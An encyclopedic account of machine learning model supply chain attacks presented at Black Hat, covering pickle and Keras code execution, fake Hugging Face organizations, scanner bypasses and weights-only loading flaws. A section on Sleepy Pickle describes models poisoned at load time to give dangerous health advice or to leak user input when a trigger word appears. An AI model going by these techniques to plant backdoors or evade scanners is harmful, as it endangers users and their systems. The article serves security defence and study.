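# Machine learning model supply chain attacks presented at Black Hat

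## How a model file can run code, and what Black Hat heard before 2024

A supply chain attack reaches its target through something the target obtains from others, such as a software package. Trained machine learning models are now shared much as packages are. Their makers upload them to public websites, and other people's programs download and open them. Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them, so an attacker who gets such a file onto one of these sites, or substitutes it for a genuine file in transit, may be able to break into the computers of everyone who loads it.

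Researchers have presented much of the work on this route at Black Hat, a series of computer security conferences that Jeff Moss founded in 1997 (Sheridan, 2017, *Best of Black Hat*). Its main talks, the Briefings, are peer-reviewed. Black Hat announced more than 100 of them for its 2026 event in Las Vegas, along with training courses and tool demonstrations. It also holds events in Europe, Asia and the Middle East.

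### What people share when they share a model

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted until the model does its job. The model also needs a description of its architecture, which specifies how many layers it has, their types, and how they connect. Loading code builds the layers and fills them with the weights it reads from disk. This code usually comes from a library such as PyTorch, though some formats let the model's author supply part of it (for example, through Lambda layers in Keras, another library).

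People publish models on model hubs, websites from which people and programs can download them. The largest is Hugging Face, where each model has a two-part name, such as example-lab/small-model. The part before the slash is the namespace, which identifies the user or organization that owns the account.

*How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, Peng Zhou's 2024 Black Hat Asia talk, traced a model file's route from the hub to the computers that load it. A library on the user's machine downloads the files, and a loading function in that library opens them. One line of code containing the model's name can trigger both steps, so the user may never handle a file directly. From a developer's laptop, the model may move to a shared server or to the company's MLOps platform, the software an organization uses to train, store, track and serve its models. Any dangerous content in the file can run on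 each computer that loads it.

### Pickle, step by step

Serialization means writing a program's objects to a file, and deserialization means rebuilding them from it. Python's built-in serialization format is pickle. A pickle file holds instructions rather than a list of values. Python's developers define a pickle in source code comments as "a program for a virtual pickle machine".

The machine executes each instruction once, from first to last, with no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Instructions place objects on top of a stack and remove them from the top. The machine also has a memo, whose numbered slots hold objects it will need again. When it reaches the STOP instruction, the object left on the stack is the result.

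Zhou's slides include a harmless example, a file that rebuilds a dictionary (Python's lookup table) with one entry, "sym2idx". That entry's value is an OrderedDict, a dictionary type from Python's standard library, which maps two text symbols to 0 and 1. The table below omits the format-version instruction and the instructions that copy objects into the memo.

| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
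| --- | --- | --- |
| EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | dictionary |
| BINUNICODE | Adds the text "sym2idx" | dictionary, "sym2idx" |
| GLOBAL | Looks up the name OrderedDict in the module "collections" and adds what it finds | dictionary, "sym2idx", the OrderedDict class |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | dictionary, "sym2idx", the OrderedDict class, no arguments |
| REDUCE | Removes the top two items, calls the class with the arguments, adds the result | dictionary, "sym2idx", a new empty OrderedDict |
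| MARK, then two texts and two numbers | Adds a marker, then an end-of-sequence symbol, 0, "the" and 1 | the same three items, then the marker and four values |
| SETITEMS | Moves the values above the marker into the OrderedDict | dictionary, "sym2idx", the filled OrderedDict |
| SETITEM | Files the OrderedDict under "sym2idx" | the finished dictionary |
| STOP | Returns the result | empty |

Pickle has dedicated instructions for common types such as numbers and plain dictionaries. It has none for OrderedDict, so the file needs instructions that name the class (GLOBAL), prepare its arguments (EMPTY_TUPLE) and call it (REDUCE). The format is flexible because the same three steps can rebuild objects that pickle's designers did not anticipate.

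By default, the machine imports whatever class or function the file names, not only OrderedDict. Python's standard library includes functions that start other programs, delete files, or run text as Python code. If a file names one of these at the GLOBAL step and supplies a suitable argument, REDUCE calls it with the permissions of whoever opened the file. The file doesn't need to contain the function's code, because a pickle stores functions by name only and the machine loads the code from the victim's Python installation.

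Python's developers have always been open about this. In version 2.3 they removed the remaining safety tests from the unpickling code, and their comments in the source describe the change as the end of any pretense that untrusted pickles might be safe. The warning at the top of Python's *pickle* documentation now reads "Only unpickle data you trust." The documentation also explains how to restrict the GLOBAL step to an approved list of names. PyTorch's later weights-only loading takes this approach, though how well such lists prevent attacks has been disputed from the start.

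### "Sour Pickles", 2011

Marco Slaviero of the security firm SensePost brought the subject to Black Hat USA on 4 August 2011. In the abstract, Black Hat's *Sour Pickles* (2011), he wrote that everyone knew pickle could run functions, but the published attacks were toy examples and nobody had written a guide. He wanted to know how much an attacker who already controls a pickle can do.

Slaviero's accompanying paper, *Sour Pickles*, showed that an attacker who controls a pickle can read the victim's files, run arbitrary Python and plant code that keeps running afterwards. The pickle machine will also import modules that the victim's program had not loaded. An attacker can add instructions to the front of a legitimate pickle and have them clean up after themselves, so that the original object still loads and the program continues as normal. This matters for models because a user whose model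 loads and works has little reason to suspect anything.

Slaviero also surveyed public Python code through two code search engines and the 100 most downloaded Python applications on SourceForge, then a major host of open-source software. He looked for obvious flaws, such as programs that unpickled data straight from a web request, and searched the web for bug reports containing pickle's characteristic error messages. He found "a number of" vulnerable applications, which is good evidence that the flaw existed in ordinary software. But he gave no count and did not analyse full source code, so the survey is a poor measure of how common the flaw was.

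His examples came from the software of the time:

- Peach, a tool for testing programs with malformed input, sent pickles over the network in clear text, and an attacker could exploit it before giving a password.
- Web caches, including some belonging to the US broadcaster PBS, held pickled pages that anonymous outsiders could overwrite.
- PyTables, a library for large scientific datasets, would in some circumstances unpickle the title of a table.

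SensePost's *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* (2011) lists the bugs covered in the talk, including some in web applications, peer-to-peer software and a Linux distribution. Slaviero released two tools with the talk. Anapickle examined a pickle without loading it and could insert attack code, and converttopickle translated a subset of Python into pickle instructions.

The paper does not mention machine learning models, and the closest thing it covers is PyTables. But Slaviero argued that people who worry about malicious clients should also worry about malicious servers. A model hub is a server whose contents come from strangers. He advised never passing pickles between parties with unequal trust, checking a cryptographic signature before loading, and preferably using another format. He did not trust lists of approved functions, having escaped a supposedly safe unpickler that allowed only four of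 Python's built-in functions.

### Pickle becomes a model format

Machine learning libraries, by contrast, adopted pickle. PyTorch's standard functions for saving and loading use it by default, as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains, and usually write files ending in .pt or .pth. Zhou later also found pickle-loading calls in model libraries from Hugging Face, Baidu, Meta and NVIDIA. Pickle is convenient because it comes with Python, handles custom objects, and lets a researcher stop training, save everything and resume later. Using it wasn't reckless while people loaded only files they had saved themselves, but they kept using it after they began sharing those files.

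The security company Trail of Bits made the connection publicly in March 2021, in *Never a dill moment*. The company's researchers added code to a model from an official PyTorch tutorial. When a user loaded the altered model, the code listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. The researchers also noted that the GLOBAL step is dangerous even without REDUCE, because importing a module runs its code.

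Fickling, an open-source tool released with the post, contains its own version of the pickle machine. It works out what the instructions would do without running them, and prints the equivalent Python in readable form. It can flag suspicious calls, but if it finds none, it warns that the file may still be unsafe. Like Anapickle, it can also insert code. Harmon, Sultanik and colleagues (2021) presented the work at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in *Exploiting Machine Learning Pickle Files*.

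Trail of Bits had reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers that January. They replied within two days that they would consider more warnings, but that users were responsible for establishing whether a third-party model was trustworthy. Models listed on PyTorch's own hub were checked for quality and usefulness, but nobody ran background checks on the publishers or audited the code carefully. Trail of Bits thought this insufficient. Its best argument was that an attacker can put code into a model file while the published source code stays clean, so even a diligent user who reads the source would find nothing wrong.

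Another speaker returned to Slaviero's subject at DEF CON in 2022 with "Backdooring Pickles: A decade only made things worse". The abstract, available in TIB's *Backdooring Pickles* (TIB is a German research library), explicitly links the talk to "Sour Pickles" and notes that machine learning frameworks adopted pickles even though Python's documentation already called them insecure in 2011. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) described three malicious pickle files that people had uploaded to public repositories in the preceding months. The files installed Cobalt Strike, Metasploit and Mythic, which are toolkits for controlling other people's computers. HiddenLayer is an AI security company that sells defences against these threats, and three files are too few to show how common such attacks were, but they do show that malicious pickles existed outside conference talks.

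### Safetensors, a format without instructions

Hugging Face responded with safetensors, a format that has no way to name a function. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header, written in JSON, a common text format, lists each tensor (an array of numbers) with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers. To load a tensor, the library looks up its position and reads the bytes there. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, the header is limited to 100 MB so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the computer's memory.

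Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI wanted an outside review before making safetensors their default format. Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks on the review in March 2023. In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. The most interesting was that the library ignored any data after the last tensor. An attacker could therefore append a second model in another format, producing a file that one program read as a harmless safetensors model and another as a backdoored Keras model. To illustrate the point, the auditors made their own report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data at the end.

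The finding of undetermined severity concerned the script that converts old PyTorch files to safetensors. To convert a pickle, the script first had to load it, and it did so without restrictions, so a malicious file could run its code during the conversion meant to make it safe. The auditors left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers. Dahlgren and colleagues counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, including this one, but the fix here was a warning and a confirmation prompt. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, which describes the format fairly but understates the problem with the converter.

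Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), the PyTorch Foundation's technology chief called it a de facto standard for distributing models with open weights. The format's guarantee covers only the file that holds the weights, and the architecture and loading code still have to come from somewhere else.

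### Malicious models and poisoned models

Safe loading also does not prevent harm from a model's learned behaviour. A malicious model carries code meant to harm the computer that loads or runs it, so the harm falls first on that machine. In a poisoned model, somebody has altered the learned behaviour to serve an attacker, which harms whoever relies on the model's output. The file may contain no code at all.

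In June 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* introduced Sleepy Pickle, a technique in which code in a model file alters the model itself during loading. The company reasoned that malicious code runs on an unfamiliar computer, where a sandbox or firewall may keep it from stealing or damaging anything. But the code can still reach the model, because both are in the same Python process. It can change some of the model's weights or replace the functions that handle its input and output.

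Trail of Bits built three demonstrations. For the first, its researchers worked out a small change to the weights of GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model, that would make it say that drinking bleach cures the flu while leaving its other knowledge intact. The code that applied the change added less than 0.1% to the size of the file and used the computer's time zone to determine whether to run. In the second, the altered model recorded what users typed and released it to anyone who entered a secret trigger word. The third added malicious links to the summaries a model wrote. These are proofs of concept, and the post gives no success rates. Comparing the weights stored on disk with a clean copy will not reveal the change, because it happens in memory.

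Safetensors would block this method of delivery because loading the file would not run any code. An attacker could still make the same change to GPT-2-XL beforehand and upload the result as a safetensors file, and the model would still recommend bleach. Trail of Bits considers that attack cruder because anyone who downloads the model could find the altered behaviour. It advised using safer formats and taking models only from trusted organizations. On a hub, the main sign of which organization a model comes from is the namespace before its name.

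## Confused Learning, April 2024: fake company accounts and code inside Keras models

A namespace is weak evidence of who published a model. Adrian Wood and Mary Walker, security engineers at the file-hosting company Dropbox, explained why in their talk "Confused Learning: Supply Chain Attacks through Machine Learning Models" at Black Hat Asia on 18 April 2024. Wood worked on Dropbox's red team, a group that attacks its own employer, with permission, to find weaknesses. Walker worked in threat intelligence, the study of real attackers and their tools.

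The talk grew out of attacks on companies' machine learning systems that Wood had described at DEF CON's AI Village in August 2023. He had carried out some of them for bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. He published a written account under the name 5stars217.

### Employees who joined a stranger's account

Wood originally planned to impersonate well-known companies by registering their names on Hugging Face, uploading malicious models under those names, and relying on the brands to attract downloads. Any user could create an organization, a shared account with administrators and members, under any name that was still free. The user's email address did not have to match the company.

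Then engineers from those companies began asking to join. They had found the accounts themselves and assumed their employers ran them. This happened repeatedly, with different companies, and Wood named it organization confusion. He let the engineers in. As administrator, he could see and change whatever they uploaded, including private models. An attacker in this position doesn't have to persuade anyone to try an unfamiliar model, because the attacker can alter one the target already uses.

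In *Confused Learning*, an ITSPmagazine interview from a few weeks before the talk, Wood said he had registered Dropbox's own name this way, along with the names of companies that offered bounties. When an altered model ran, it was usually in the company's machine learning pipeline, the automated system that fetches, tests and trains models. These pipelines need access to private training data, and Wood found that they often also held passwords for other data stores and had few security tools monitoring them. An intruder who starts from an office laptop normally has to work through the network to reach such data. Wood's code checked network addresses before fetching its main component, so that strangers who downloaded the model would not receive that component.

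Wood and Walker (2024) said in the abstract of a related talk that February, *A cactus coup at the goldrush saloon*, that the technique had compromised some of the world's largest companies. Wood also reported earning several bounties. But he did not publish how many names he registered, how many employees joined or how many companies he got into. His account is good evidence that organization confusion worked against real companies, but it doesn't show the success rate.

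At the same time, he tried other routes, including typosquatting, which means registering a name that people will misread or mistype as a familiar one. He also tried model confusion, which Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* (2024) described in a preview of the talk. The attacker learns the name of a component that a company keeps private and publishes a malicious one under the same name, hoping the company's software will fetch the public copy. Wood adapted this from dependency confusion, Alex Birsan's earlier attack on software packages. Wood later rated organization confusion the most effective of these ways to put a malicious model in front of people.

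### A layer that leaves the prediction alone

Wood also needed a model that would run his code and still work. He used Keras, in which each layer of a model passes its output to the next. A standard layer's behavior depends on its weights and a few settings, while a Lambda layer holds a Python function that the model's developer wrote. Developers use Lambda layers for small jobs that no standard layer does, such as rescaling numbers between two steps. Keras saves the function with the model and calls it when data passes through the layer.

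That function could do more than arithmetic. In Wood's models, it ran his code and then returned its input unchanged. Suppose a model has two layers, f and g, so that its prediction for an input x is g(f(x)). Adding a Lambda layer h between them makes the prediction g(h(f(x))). If h returns its input, h(f(x)) equals f(x) and the prediction stays the same, so testing the model's accuracy will not reveal the extra layer. Reading the files on Hugging Face did not help much either, because Keras had stored the function in compiled form inside a metadata file.

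Keras's developers had already begun to close this route. Version 2.13, released in 2023, added a safe mode that is on by default. When someone loads a model in the newer .keras format, safe mode stops Keras from rebuilding the function in a Lambda layer. Two days before the Black Hat talk, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, warned that earlier versions had no such check. The CVE catalogue, a public list of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-3660.

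Safe mode had gaps. A .keras file includes a configuration file that lists the classes and functions Keras needs to rebuild the model. According to CVE-2025-1550, an attacker could list other Python functions there, and Keras would call them even in safe mode. Pickle has much the same weakness, since a pickle file also specifies what to call. Keras 3.9 restricted which modules a file could refer to, but an attacker could still use some functions within Keras itself, and CVE-2025-8747 records a further bypass that affected versions up to 3.10.

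CVE-2025-9905 is closer to Wood's original attack. Keras's loader for the older .h5 format ignored the safe mode setting, so a Lambda layer in an .h5 file could run its code while the user believed the protection was on. Version 3.11.3 fixed this, so anyone relying on safe mode needs at least that version.

### What the defenders saw

One company's security software flagged an early version of Wood's attack, but an investigator wrote that "this behavior may be expected due to machine learning training". The investigator advised the team to confirm this with the person training the model, and the matter went no further. The mistake is understandable because training jobs routinely download files, start other programs and run unfamiliar code for hours, which would look alarming on an accountant's computer. Wood pointed out that submitting the suspicious file to a public malware-scanning service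 would have identified it as Sliver, another remote-control toolkit. This is one incident, told by the attacker, but it shows that detecting an intrusion is of little use if the people who read the alert don't know what normal training looks like.

An attacker with access to a pipeline can often reach the company's internal store of models, and Wood wanted to know how hard it would be to poison a model there. He chose Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion weights, and EasyEdit, an open-source tool for changing individual facts in a model. He used MEND, one of several editing methods in EasyEdit, in which small helper networks turn a single corrected example into a change to the model's weights. These networks are trained to affect unrelated answers as little as possible. Wood supplied a question about the capital of Australia, the right answer (Canberra) and the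 answer he wanted (Sydney).

Wood said he was no expert in this kind of work and was surprised at how easy it was. He published no tests of whether the model still gave the false answer when the question was reworded, or of what else the edit changed. It's also unclear how far he went inside a real company. He told ITSPmagazine that he had made the change through his remote access to a pipeline, but in his 2023 post he presented it as a proof of concept and urged bounty hunters to stop before this point. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, which reproduces an entry on Wood's work from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also calls it a demonstration and treats the harm to a company as hypothetical.

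Walker pointed out that companies also use editing tools legitimately, so even a complete log might record a change to a model without showing that it was hostile. Wood proposed tracking each model's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it afterward. A new version with different contents and no recorded experiment behind it would then stand out. He thought many companies already had some of the necessary records. For example, a company that trains on European customers' data may have to retrain a model after a customer asks it to delete their information, so it needs to know which data went into each version.

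### Walker's hunt for Lambda layers

Dropbox's threat intelligence team searched Hugging Face for malicious Keras models in 2023 and into 2024. Walker, who knew nothing about machine learning when she started, turned the scripts from that search into an open-source tool, which Dropbox's *Bhakti* documents.

Bhakti's main script takes a model from the user's disk or from Hugging Face, looks for a Lambda layer and tries to extract the code inside so that an analyst can read it. The tool also includes three rules for YARA, a program that searches files for patterns. One flags every Keras model with a Lambda layer. The other two look for Lambda layers that use a library for making web requests or one for starting other programs. A layer that rescales numbers would not need either library. Another component runs on Amazon's cloud and automatically checks models on Hugging Face.

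The tool covers only Keras models that run on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and carry code in a Lambda layer. The script reads .h5 files and the metadata file from an older TensorFlow format, but not pickle files. A match on the broadest rule is weak evidence of an attack because Lambda layers have legitimate uses, so someone still has to read the extracted code.

Wood and Walker mentioned analysing thousands of models in their February abstract, and Wood told ITSPmagazine they had excellent data on the tool's results. Dropbox's description of bhakti gives no detection rate or count of malicious models. Walker hoped outsiders would write more rules after the release. In June 2025, however, Ecosyste.ms' *Bhakti*, a record of the project's activity, listed no forks (copies made for further development) and no changes since 15 April 2024, three days before the talk. Bhakti is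 best understood as a working example of how to inspect one kind of model.

### Wood's case for changing the hub

By March 2024 security companies were regularly announcing that they had found malicious models on Hugging Face. Wood, writing as 5stars217, argued in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* that they were concentrating on the wrong thing. A malicious file harms nobody until someone runs it. Since some model formats can contain programs, he expected a large public hub to hold a few harmful models more or less forever. He approved of scanning and safetensors, but worried more about the features that bring people to a malicious file and make them trust it.

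He also suspected that many of the malicious models then on Hugging Face came from bounty hunters and red teams. He had recognized his own code in articles about the discoveries. If he was right, the number of malicious files found in that period is a poor measure of how many criminals were using the hub. He expected criminals to take over the accounts behind popular models instead, as they had done on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages.

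Wood's most important proposal was to check who registers a company's name, for example by requiring an email address at the company's domain. Hugging Face already had a voluntary check. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that 199 of 6,243 organizations (3.19%) had verified that they controlled a web domain. With so few verified accounts, users could learn almost nothing from a missing verification badge. Wood had not noticed the badge during most of his attacks, and saw no sign that it changed people's behaviour.

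In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* let paying organizations with a verified domain require an administrator to approve new users whose email addresses match that domain. This helps companies that have already claimed their names, but Wood had exploited companies that hadn't. It is unclear whether Hugging Face now checks a person's connection to a company before letting them register its name.

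The owner of a fake organization could also invite a company's employees by email, and the invitation looked official because it came from Hugging Face. Wood wanted invitations to come from the user who sent them, so that employees would see a stranger's address. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face has changed this. By June 2026, Hugging Face's *Changelog* described a feature that lets administrators invite outside collaborators with access to only one group of repositories. This protects a genuine organization from its guests, but it doesn't protect employees invited to a fake organization, because the attacker is the administrator.

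For look-alike names, Wood pointed to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, whose maintainers had considered comparing new names with popular ones by Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another. Replacing the letter l with the numeral 1 gives a distance of one. He also criticized Hugging Face's font, which made those two characters hard to tell apart. It is unclear from public evidence whether Hugging Face now compares names at registration.

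Wood also wanted Hugging Face to require two-factor login once a repository passed a certain level of use, as npm had done for popular packages. With two-factor login, a stolen password is not enough to take over an account. Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* described it as optional in 2025, and by April 2026 organizations on paid plans could require it of all their members. The decision therefore rests with the account's owner, whereas Wood's rule would have depended on how many other people the account could put at risk. It remains optional for an individual with a popular model and a free account, who may be the sort of target he had in mind.

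Wood also suggested looking for single browser sessions that operate several accounts. He and his peers had been careless about keeping their fake organizations separate, and he had seen real attackers make the same mistake.

### Names as a route for attack since 2024

Soon afterward, *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, by the model-security company Protect AI, listed Hugging Face accounts that used the names of Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt and other businesses without belonging to them. Several hosted models with malicious code. One model, under the name of the retailer Alshaya Group, would have sent the user's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to a remote server. The file alone is not enough to tell whether this was attempted theft or bounty research, because Wood had recommended collecting the same information as proof for a bounty claim. Protect AI also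 noted that a program downloading a model by name had no way to check whether the organization was verified.

Five software researchers attempted a broader count in 2025, comparing the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded. They identified 1,574 suspected look-alikes, of which 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics. That is about 164 models, or one in every 6,200 examined. They also found 302 look-alikes among 127,011 organizations, 4.8% of them with explicit malicious intent. Most of the similar names were probably innocent, so blocking them all would inconvenience many honest users. The count may understate the problem Wood described, though, because it would miss a fake account for a company that has no real account on the hub to compare it with.

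Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported in 2025 that when a user or organization deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again. Software that still requested a model under the old name would then receive whatever the new owner had uploaded there. If the original model was deleted, users see an error until someone replaces it. The danger is harder to notice when the old owner transferred the model to another account before deleting their own, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the software keeps working. Once an attacker registers the old name and creates a model under it, the redirect stops and the software receives the attacker's model.

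Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each service, the researchers found models whose original owners no longer existed. They registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. Deploying the model gave them access to the environment running it. On Google's service this was a container with limited reach, and on Microsoft's they obtained the permissions of the deployed endpoint. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim.

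After receiving the report in February 2025, Google began daily scans that block the deployment of models whose owners have disappeared. Unit 42 said the risk remained, and it is not clear whether Hugging Face has stopped releasing old names. Developers can protect themselves by pinning a model, which means requesting an exact revision by its identifier as well as the model's name. An attacker's replacement will not contain that revision, so the download fails. Developers can also keep a checked copy in storage they control.

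These tests strongly support Wood's argument. Nobody had to trick an employee, and a user who had originally chosen a trustworthy publisher could still have received an attacker's model. A format without executable code would have kept Unit 42 out of the machines, but it would not have prevented them from replacing the model.

A criminal campaign in 2026 also relied on impersonation. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release with almost the same description as the original. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack didn't use the model's weights, so neither safetensors nor Keras's safe mode would have protected anyone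 who followed the instructions.

The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered the figures almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count therefore doesn't show how many victims there were. Walker had told Dark Reading two years earlier that models from unknown people often became popular suddenly, and somebody seems to have faked that popularity here. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

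Not all of Wood's proposals would have caught this attack. Turning "openai" into "open-oss" takes four single-character changes, probably too many for a simple spelling check to flag, and the account did not use OpenAI's exact name. His suggestion about linking accounts looks more promising. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under another account, and their script fetched its commands from the same web address as the fake OpenAI release. That account uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before the researchers identified the fake release.

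## Scanners and safer loading, 2024 to 2026

Hugging Face was already scanning uploaded pickle files when Wood and Walker spoke at Black Hat Asia in April 2024. But Peng Zhou, an associate professor at Shanghai University who spoke at the same conference, built models that raised no alert in the scan, ran code on the user's computer and copied themselves into the user's Hugging Face account.

### Peng Zhou's self-spreading models

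Many libraries that work with Hugging Face come from other organizations, and each opens model files in its own way. Zhou reviewed the code of 33 of them. Fifteen called pickle's loading functions, and he judged 58 of the 75 calls unsafe because an outsider could supply the file. NVIDIA's NeMo had 24 of the unsafe calls, but he found no way to exploit them through Hugging Face's official instructions. He could exploit six calls in other libraries that way. Three were in Hugging Face's own Transformers library, and there was one each in PaddleNLP from Baidu, mbrl-lib from Meta and Stable-Baselines3, a library for training agents by trial and error. A user only had to copy the loading code shown on a model's page or follow an example in the documentation.

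Zhou's demonstration code only created a file named HACKED. To make a model spread, he added a command that uploaded it to the victim's Hugging Face account under the same model name. Loading that copy would repeat the process. He got this working for five of the six calls. An attacker would still need to persuade the first victim to load the model, but later victims would find it under the name of someone they might know. Zhou used a test account as the victim, so the demonstrations show that such a worm can work but not how fast it would spread.

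Hugging Face's check was based on Picklescan, an open-source static scanner, which inspects a model file without running it. It extracts the names of the functions a pickle would import and compares them with two lists. At the time of the talk, the site showed approved names in white, known-dangerous names in red with a warning that the file was unsafe, and all other names in orange with no warning.

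The orange names were the problem because they could include functions that call dangerous ones. For example, a numerical library might have a helper function that passes text to a function that runs system commands, which is on the list of dangerous functions. If a pickle file names the helper, the dangerous function's name doesn't appear in the file, because the call to it is in the library's own code. Zhou used such helpers in some demonstrations, and in others he put the pickle data where the scanner did not look.

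He wanted Hugging Face to treat every unlisted function as dangerous until someone had reviewed it, to stop automatic downloads of files it had flagged, and to review libraries before integrating them. He advised library maintainers to avoid pickle or accept only approved functions. He doubted that every AI scientist could become a security expert, and suggested that users load downloaded models only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access.

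### The same problem in R

At Black Hat USA in August 2024, Kasimir Schulz and Tom Bonner of HiddenLayer presented *We R in a right pickle with all these insecure serialization formats*, which examined RDS, the format in which the statistical language R saves objects. Like pickle, RDS is a series of instructions for a small virtual machine. Schulz and Bonner exploited promises, which are expressions that R stores but does not evaluate until something uses their value. An attacker can put code in a promise inside an RDS file. Loading the file appears harmless, but the code runs when the user first uses the object.

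R's developers responded by checking whether the object a file returned was a promise. Schulz and Bonner got around this by putting the promise inside another object. The check also covered only one loading function, and R loads its packages through a different one. CRAN, the main public archive of R packages, had 21,122 of them at the time. Schulz and Bonner concluded that once a format can execute arbitrary code, defences added later are likely to leave gaps, and much of what happened to pickle scanners afterwards supports this.

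### Malicious files that people actually uploaded

JFrog, which sells software supply chain security, reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in February 2024. Its best-known example opened a remote-control connection to an address on a South Korean research network, and JFrog thought researchers might have been responsible. That fits Wood's suspicion that bounty hunters had uploaded many of the files. A year later, the security company ReversingLabs found two models that also opened remote connections. Picklescan missed them because the files were malformed, but Python ran the malicious instructions before it reached the damaged part. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than an active campaign. Hugging Face removed them within a day, and Picklescan's maintainer changed the tool to handle damaged files.

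Rapid7 described a case that looks more serious. The pickle files delivered a remote-access tool that attackers, including a group with suspected links to the Chinese state, had used elsewhere. But modified copies of the tool circulate publicly, so its presence doesn't identify who uploaded the models.

Broader searches suggest that malicious pickles are rare. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one scan of more than 700,000 Hugging Face models that found 91 malicious ones, and another of 12,793 that found 14. The second rate is more than eight times the first, perhaps because the scans used different tools and samples, and neither count includes malicious files that the tool missed. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most known samples had fewer than 200 downloads, although some proofs of concept had more than 2,000.

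### Weights-only loading and the path it missed

PyTorch's developers tried to make loading itself safer. In 2022 they introduced weights-only loading, which restricts what a pickle file may rebuild to an approved list and stops with an error if the file refers to anything else. It therefore blocks unfamiliar helper functions, as Peng Zhou wanted. Users had to turn the setting on until PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, made it the default.

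PyTorch 2.6 also fixed a serious flaw in weights-only loading. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), published on 18 April, credits Ji'an Zhou with discovering that a model file could run code even with weights-only loading turned on. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected every version up to 2.5.1. Anyone who had upgraded to 2.6 already had the fix when the advisory was published, but in older versions, turning on weights-only loading didn't fully protect users.

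Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song, security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, explained the flaw at Black Hat USA on 6 August 2025 and again at DEF CON two days later. The cause was TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program in a restricted language so it can run without Python. According to Conference Intel's AI-generated summary of the talk, *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, PyTorch handled these files in separate code with more than 2,000 built-in operations. The approved list for pickles did not apply to those operations, and two of them could read and write files on the user's computer. An attacker who can write files can often get a program to run one of them later.

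According to Conference Intel, the researchers ran code this way through Transformers and vLLM, which serves language models to users. The maintainers of both fixed the problem, but some projects that depend on PyTorch had pinned a vulnerable version and kept installing it. Pinning the library that opens a model can therefore preserve an old flaw, even though pinning the model itself protects users from a replaced file, as in Unit 42's tests. In the abstract of their DEF CON talk, *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song said the finding overturned the established understanding of the setting. That is fair for TorchScript files, but it doesn't mean the approved list had failed for ordinary pickles.

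Other researchers found weaknesses in the restricted loader. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a flaw that let a malicious file corrupt memory and potentially run code. This is CVE-2026-24747, which affects PyTorch 2.9.1 and earlier, according to Rankiteo's *PyTorch Vulnerability Allows Memory Corruption Leading to Remote Code Execution*. An approved list controls which objects a file may create, but the loader must also check that the values describing those objects are valid.

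Inga Cherny, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, described a memory error in PyTorch in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (2026). A file could declare a large tensor but contain very little data. PyTorch relied on the declared size, so later operations could read and write memory beyond the space it had reserved. Cherny reported this to Meta in December 2025, and Meta closed the report as out of scope the next month. She calls the result full system compromise, but she demonstrates the memory error more clearly than the steps from it to running code.

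TorchScript came up again in a talk at Black Hat Asia in 2026. According to Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*, researchers used a TorchScript file to exploit a memory flaw despite weights-only loading, and attacked a running installation of the search software OpenSearch this way.

Weights-only loading is also strict enough to block harmless models. It rejected 219 of 1,496 Hugging Face models in one test that Pradhan and colleagues cite, and 37.7% of harmless models in another that Liu and colleagues cite. The rate depends heavily on the sample. When Pradhan and colleagues tried 3,000 popular text-generation models, the setting rejected only 54. Most rejections involve models that rely on their own libraries, and some of those libraries' developers tell users to turn the protection off. NVIDIA turned it off inside NeMo after PyTorch changed its default, so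 NeMo's users lost the protection without choosing to.

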